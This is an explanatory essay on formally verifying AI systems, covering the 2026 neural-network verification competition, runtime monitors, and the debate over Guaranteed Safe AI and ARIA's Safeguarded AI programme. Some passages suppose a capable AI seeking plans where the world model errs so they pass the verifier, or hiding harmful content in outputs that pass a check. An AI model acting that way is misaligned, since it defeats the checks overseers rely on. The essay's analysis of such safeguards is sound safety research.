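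Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Progress is clearest on 186 problems about 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all of them, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

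The overall rate of 94% is high partly because almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. The winner settled 160 of 200 problems on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, though its own team had proposed these problems and left out the easiest ones. Difficulty also depends on how many inputs can vary. The winner settled 20 of 21 problems about networks with up to 68 million parameters that draw a vehicle on the road ahead, but only five input numbers vary in those problems, whereas every pixel may vary in an image classifier's problem. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, appears in 18 problems, the smallest of which allow changes to only one pixel.

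In most of the image problems, the verifier must determine whether a slight change to one particular picture can change the network's answer. One benchmark, for example, moves a robot's camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof is little evidence of whether a car will brake for a pedestrian. The verifiers also have bugs. The tool that came fourth gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require any tool that declares a property true to supply a proof that another program can check.

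Language models are well beyond this range. Most are transformers, and the competition's transformer benchmark uses image classifiers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The sentence classifiers show what is possible for language today. One language model rewords each sentence in several ways, and another converts every version into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then tries to prove that a small network correctly classifies every point in the box that contains those lists. Such a network could screen requests to a medical chatbot. The proof does not cover the language models that produced the numbers, or rewordings whose numbers fall outside the box.

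For the language model itself, engineers can settle for a statistical certificate. They define a distribution of prompts, draw a random sample from it, and count how often the model breaks a rule. If it breaks none in n independent trials, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate on that distribution is below about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 trials. The method works for models of any size because this bound depends only on the number of trials. But a rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 failures in a million conversations, and the certificate does not apply to an attacker who chooses prompts that the distribution rarely produces. Two of the competition's tools use a related statistical method for networks too large for them to verify.

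### Building a system that will pass

Instead of checking a finished system, designers can use the specification to guide its construction. In inductive synthesis, a learner proposes a design and an oracle, usually a program, looks for a counterexample. If the oracle finds one, the learner must propose a design that handles it too. Suppose the learner must choose how far from an obstacle a car travelling at 20 m/s should start its emergency stop. It proposes 30 m, and the oracle finds a dry road where the car needs 35 m. It then proposes 35 m, and the oracle finds a slippery road where the car needs 60 m. It proposes 60 m, and the oracle finds no more counterexamples. The final design comes with a proof only if the oracle is a verifier, because a falsifier can miss counterexamples.

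In this example, a counterexample permanently rules out a bad design. Training a neural network on new examples doesn't guarantee lasting improvement, because it can make the network worse at what it did well before. Fremont and colleagues took the retrained TaxiNet, which succeeded in 82% of runs, and trained it further with 20% more images. When the extra images all came from the runway crossing, where the network had been failing, its success rate fell to 73%. When they were of the general kind, its success rate rose to 85%.

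Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. The competition's networks include classifiers of small photographs trained with one of the best current methods. One of them labels 84% of its test pictures correctly, and for 66% a verifier can prove that no change of up to 2/255 in each pixel's brightness would alter the correct answer. A similar network, trained to withstand changes four times as large, labels 57% correctly, and a verifier can prove that it withstands those changes for 35%. Networks trained in the ordinary way label well over 90% of the same pictures correctly.

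Safe learning puts the guarantee outside the learned component. Engineers compute a safety envelope in advance, which is the set of states from which the car can still avoid a collision, and leave the learned controller unrestricted inside it. On the slippery road, a car travelling at 20 m/s is inside the envelope as long as the nearest obstacle is more than 60 m away. Computing an envelope requires much more computation as the number of variables grows. A grid with 100 values for each of six variables has a trillion cells. The method also still needs reliable perception to determine where the car is in relation to the envelope.

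According to the 2022 article, there will "always be environments in which we do not have a provable guarantee", so a system also needs protection while it is running. The classic form of runtime assurance is the Simplex design, which pairs a complex, unverified controller with a simple, verified one. A monitor hands control to the simple controller before the system can leave its safe states. The monitor must switch early enough to allow for the time between its checks. If it checks the car's distance every 0.1 seconds, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 2 m between checks, so on the slippery road it must switch at 62 m rather than 60 m.

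SOTER, a programming framework for robots that Ankush Desai, Seshia and others presented in 2019, implements this design. The programmer supplies the two controllers and the safety specification. If these satisfy certain conditions, the framework guarantees that the combination meets the specification, however the unverified controller behaves. It also returns control to the unverified controller once the robot is well clear of danger, so the robot does not have to use the cautious one for the rest of its task.

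The track tests suggest which failures such a monitor would catch. In four of the six unsafe runs, the team blamed planning, typically because the car kept switching between plans to yield and plans to go first. A monitor that measured the distance to the pedestrian could have stopped the car. In the run that ended in a collision, however, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. A monitor that relied on the same detections would have missed the pedestrian too, so it needs its own sensor. Stopping is also not always a safe fallback, for example in the fast lane of a motorway.

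### When AI writes the proofs

AI has made some verification much less work. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, settled 3,108 problems without a recorded error. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months by having Anthropic's Claude Code write the code.

Anthropic carried out a larger project on ordinary software with a partner called Theorem. It announced in October 2026, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Verifying seL4, the operating-system core that Russell and colleagues held up as a model, took 20 person-years. The new proofs are narrower than a full proof of correctness. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for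 RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

These proofs are about the libraries, not about Claude. A library is a fixed text with a known interface, like the printer drivers that Microsoft checks, so it avoids most of the five challenges. Nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, because a separate program checks every step of the proof, but people still have to confirm that the property proved is the one they care about. A proof about Claude's own behaviour would have to model Claude as the system S, with its billions of parameters, and specify what it should do in any conversation. Similarly, Claude might prove that a car's braking software never crashes, but the neural network that interprets the camera's images could still miss a pedestrian.

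## Do the challenges count for or against proving advanced AI safe?

People on opposite sides of the argument about proving AI safe cite Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving even very capable AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Seshia is one of its 17 authors, along with Stuart Russell and Jeannette Wing. The paper lists the 2022 article as a central example of its approach and cites the 2016 version for the difficulties that AI poses for formal methods. Andrew Dickson, who published a critique of this and a related proposal the same year, calls the 2022 article excellent and uses it as evidence that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are out of reach.

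Both sides can fairly cite the article. It explains what engineers would need in order to prove something about a self-driving car, and why they don't have it. Dalrymple and colleagues think researchers can supply much of what is missing, partly with the help of AI. Dickson expects it to stay missing for the threats that matter most. The two sides disagree mainly about the environment E and the specification Φ, and much less about the verifier.

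### What the proposal asks for

Guaranteed safe AI has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, so it corresponds to E. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, so it corresponds to Φ. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The 2022 article asks for a model of the learned component in the system S, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a verifier can instead check the AI's output and ignore how the AI produced it. For example, if an AI plans how much electricity each power station should generate tomorrow, the verifier can check the plan against a model of the grid even if nobody understands the AI. Checking only the output may avoid the third challenge altogether.

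Verifying an AI's plan rather than the AI itself also makes the first two challenges, environment modeling and formal specification, more important. If the world model leaves out an effect of the plan, the verifier will approve the plan anyway, and nobody has examined the AI for other signs of trouble. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification.

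How much work this takes depends on the task. For an AI that translates programs from one language to another, their world model consists of limits on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Their self-driving example closely follows the 2022 article, with scenarios written in Scenic, a rulebook, and a backup system that maintains a smaller set of safety rules. They ask for a model of the human body for medical diagnosis, and a model of the climate under each intervention for an AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate.

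The specification also gets harder to write. For the braking car, it can start from a distance in metres, but for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, it needs a definition of harm. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. Dalrymple and colleagues consider forbidding advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to tell what a neural network believes. An easily measured proxy for harm might work in ordinary cases but fail once a capable AI optimises to keep it low, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

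They also set a high standard for the verifier. On their scale of 0 to 10, ad hoc testing is level 1, and an automated search that uses each response to choose the next test is level 4. Only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees, because at those levels the amount left unchecked is at least known. By that standard, the guided searches in simulation that have helped self-driving cars most so far are not enough.

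### People in the world model

Many world models have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest modelling people nondeterministically, so that the specification has to hold for every behaviour in a list of possibilities. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry warn that in traffic this produces large numbers of spurious failures.

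The two positions are closer than they look. Dalrymple and colleagues allow each listed behaviour to be random, so the model could include a driver who swerves with a probability between two limits. This resembles the 2022 article's mixture of probabilities and possibilities with no probability attached. This approach reduces the false alarms, but someone still has to justify the limits.

How much a false alarm matters also depends on what the system can do instead. Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, gives a biological example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Scientists could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a human body. They could compare every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, model how each pair interacts within a tiny patch of membrane, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in.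 This would also reject some useful gene therapies.

A DNA synthesiser can tolerate such a cautious model because it can safely refuse an order, whereas a car on a motorway has to share the road with other drivers. Ammann admits that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. The check would also cover only infection, so DNA that codes for a toxin might pass.

### What an error in the world model costs

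Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the risk that remains after a proof. Suppose that at each step the world model is wrong with probability at most ε, and that the verifier has proved a policy safe for n steps. The policy is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

The proof holds only as long as the model has been right at every step, and the probabilities of being right at each step multiply. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, the chance that it is right for a million steps in a row is about 37%. A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours, after which even a flawless proof guarantees only a 37% chance that nothing has gone wrong.

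The real chance may be much higher, because many errors in a model do no harm, but the proof can't show that. To guarantee 99% over the same period, ε would have to be about one in 100 million, and somebody would have to establish that it was. If the only evidence is testing, establishing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 million steps without an error, by the same 3/n rule that gives statistical certificates for language models. At ten steps a second, a guarantee for 28 hours would therefore require more than 11 months of continuous testing.

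Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running an AI for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. Over 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, the formula gives a guarantee of 99%. But if the world model doesn't improve between periods, a hundred of them add up to a million steps, and the guarantee over all of them is again 37%.

Catching the errors while the system runs helps more. Ammann describes a version of runtime assurance in which the verifier checks only a couple of steps ahead that the trusted fallback could still recover from wherever the system will be. The system can then survive an error in the model, as long as a monitor detects it in time and the recovery does not depend on the same error.

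The formula also needs ε to hold for the steps the AI takes, which is harder to ensure with a capable AI. An AI that searches widely for plans that pass the verifier may find the ones for which the world model is wrong, because that is where a bad plan can look good. An ε measured on ordinary plans would then be far too low.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols, and nobody has a symbolic model of the physical world that is accurate enough. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Biology is even harder to model. According to Dickson, a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion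 cells. Even with a perfect model, researchers would need to know the starting state, and they spent years mapping a millionth of one human brain.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, replied that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday conditions. This does not answer the point about starting states. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. Omohundro's better reply is that engineers can design new systems that are easy to verify, so they do not have to verify existing ones.

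Ammann answers that only exact predictions need complete data. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature, and that is enough if the specification only forbids higher temperatures. So the proposal needs less than Dickson's simulation of a whole body. The objection still holds where scientists do not know all the ways harm could occur, because a crude model's bounds allow only for the mechanisms it includes.

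Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a related complaint in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. With a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone then has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put that effort into asking directly what might go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. This is an advantage because a regulator can dispute a written assumption. But the assumption may still be false, and readers may trust a document more than its assumptions deserve because it contains a proof.

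They also argue that an AI that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it sounds because an attacker has to understand only one route to a disaster, while a guarantee has to cover all of them. The AI's knowledge might also be stored in a network that nobody can audit, and people would need the world model before they let such an AI act.

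Dickson doubts that AI will help in time, because it is better at finding proofs than at the modelling and specification that come first. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and point out gaps, while people check the results. The evidence so far partly supports both. Language models can already write usable traffic scenarios and translate many requirements into logic, but their most impressive results are proofs about software.

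### Checking outputs instead of weights

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small language model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can handle. Simplifying the arithmetic by treating the numbers as exact does not help, because computers round them, so the proof may not apply to the model that actually runs.

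This is a strong objection to proving things about a language model itself, but not to checking its outputs. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2025) favours AI systems that produce each result with a certificate, which is evidence that the result can be trusted. A classic certificate in control engineering is a function that assigns a number to every state of a machine. If the number keeps falling as the machine runs, the machine must settle down. An AI can search for such a function by any method, because a simple program can check the answer. The check still uses a model of the machine and its surroundings, so certificates do not remove the first challenge.

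The approach also needs outputs that a verifier can judge. Ammann recommends it for power grids and supply chains, which scientists understand well, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what one particular person will do. Others are more hopeful about chatbots. PLDI's *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the abstract of a keynote at a programming-languages conference, promises methods that certify properties of chatbots and other frontier systems. It aims for stronger guarantees than benchmarks and red-teaming provide, which is a more modest goal than a proof about every conversation.

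A clever AI might hide something harmful in an output that passes the check. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the output is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which would convey at most one bit of information. Few practical problems have a single correct answer, though a specification can sometimes create one, for example by asking for the cheapest plan and adding a rule for ties. When there is no single correct answer, Ammann suggests limiting how much choice the AI has.

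Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware. These can tie a proof to a particular chip or program, but someone still has to trust the people who made the hardware.

### Does "guaranteed" mean certain?

Dickson writes that advocates of guaranteed safe AI mostly expect to "guarantee failure rates of 0%". Agustín Martínez Suñé objected that this misdescribes the proposal, which is to establish an upper limit on the probability of failure. The paper's definition supports him because it includes probabilistic bounds as well as proofs, and even methods that are certain to approach the right answer if they run for long enough.

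Dickson says rough estimates of failure rates would be a much more reasonable goal. A bound is stricter than an estimate because it follows logically from the world model. But if engineers estimated the model's probabilities, the bound is only as good as their estimates. The proposal is therefore more modest than Dickson suggests, though its name makes it easy to misunderstand.

Dickson's description fits an earlier paper better. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call mathematical proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They want DNA synthesisers, drones and AI chips that will not operate without a proof of safety. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, said in a talk called *Provably Safe AI* that the aim is to make harm "impossible according to the laws of physics". In a comment on *Provably safe AI*, a post about their paper, Omohundro called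 mathematical proof and the laws of physics the only two absolute guarantees. Both men later co-authored Dalrymple's paper, which helps explain why critics treat the two proposals together.

Tegmark and Omohundro support the "only path" claim with Gödel's completeness theorem. By this theorem, any statement that is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate the property, which a powerful, malicious AI may find. This inference holds for a computer with a finite number of states and a complete description.

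The lack of a safety proof does not show that a system is unsafe. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s can stop within 40 m on a dry road, but this cannot be proved from axioms that leave out the road's grip. The missing proof shows only that those axioms allow a crash.

Their examples also differ greatly in difficulty. Engineers could already write the specification for a synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a fixed list, because it only concerns strings of letters. A synthesiser that requires proof that its product is safe for humans depends on science that does not exist. Hatfield-Dodds says it would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the easier version, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, but elsewhere in the paper they also propose an AI that would judge whether any given sequence is too dangerous.

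Tegmark and Omohundro would have AI turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code, and then prove things about the code. They do not expect to verify large networks directly. Tegmark's group trained a small network to add binary numbers, converted it automatically into a Python program, and proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly. In a later talk, Tegmark reported that AI could write code and prove it met a given specification in 82% of cases in one verification language, 44% in a second and 27% in a third.

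How far this can go depends on how much of a network's knowledge fits into readable code. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) observe in *Singapore Consensus* that a physicist can usually write a program that steers a rocket, but not one that recognises the physicist's mother the way the physicist does. The job of the car's perception component resembles the second task. Their document, which followed a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, lists guaranteed safety by design among many research priorities and states that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". Tegmark and Russell helped to plan it and Dalrymple contributed, so it is not an independent endorsement.

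### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put the idea into practice through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme whose first director was David Dalrymple. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for releasing powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams across the UK were working on such guarantees by April 2025.

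In November 2025 ARIA dropped its planned machine-learning track, which would have given one organisation £18 million to develop the AI that the programme needed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so the abilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money to the mathematical tools.

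ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme later cancelled a second round of funding for AI that controls physical systems, but let the existing projects finish, and shifted its applications to cybersecurity. ARIA says on the programme's page that the original plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, but that they did.

Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that attackers cannot break into. Her new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, dated May 2026, attributes this change of aim to AI having progressed faster than expected and a timely international consensus on gatekeepers having become less likely.

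ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) is a £20 million call for proposals from teams to build and verify critical software in eight-week cycles. In each cycle, a separate team spends a week trying to break the result. ARIA kept applications open on a rolling basis after the first deadline, 1 July 2026, and promised to announce the successful teams later.

The first challenge, modelling the environment, may also favour the new focus. This is an inference, since ARIA does not say that the environment was too hard to model, but the call gives it some support. It describes the ways of attacking a computer purely by sending it data as "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable", unlike a city street. ARIA limits the environment in this way by excluding deception of staff, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical attacks on hardware. It estimates that the remaining attacks account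 for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. It also warns that a specification may be incomplete and that an attacker may do something the teams did not consider.

Other evidence suggests the change is not a retreat from the physical world. Ammann's thesis includes a plan to extend the tools, as they mature, to energy, transport and medical devices. One existing team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
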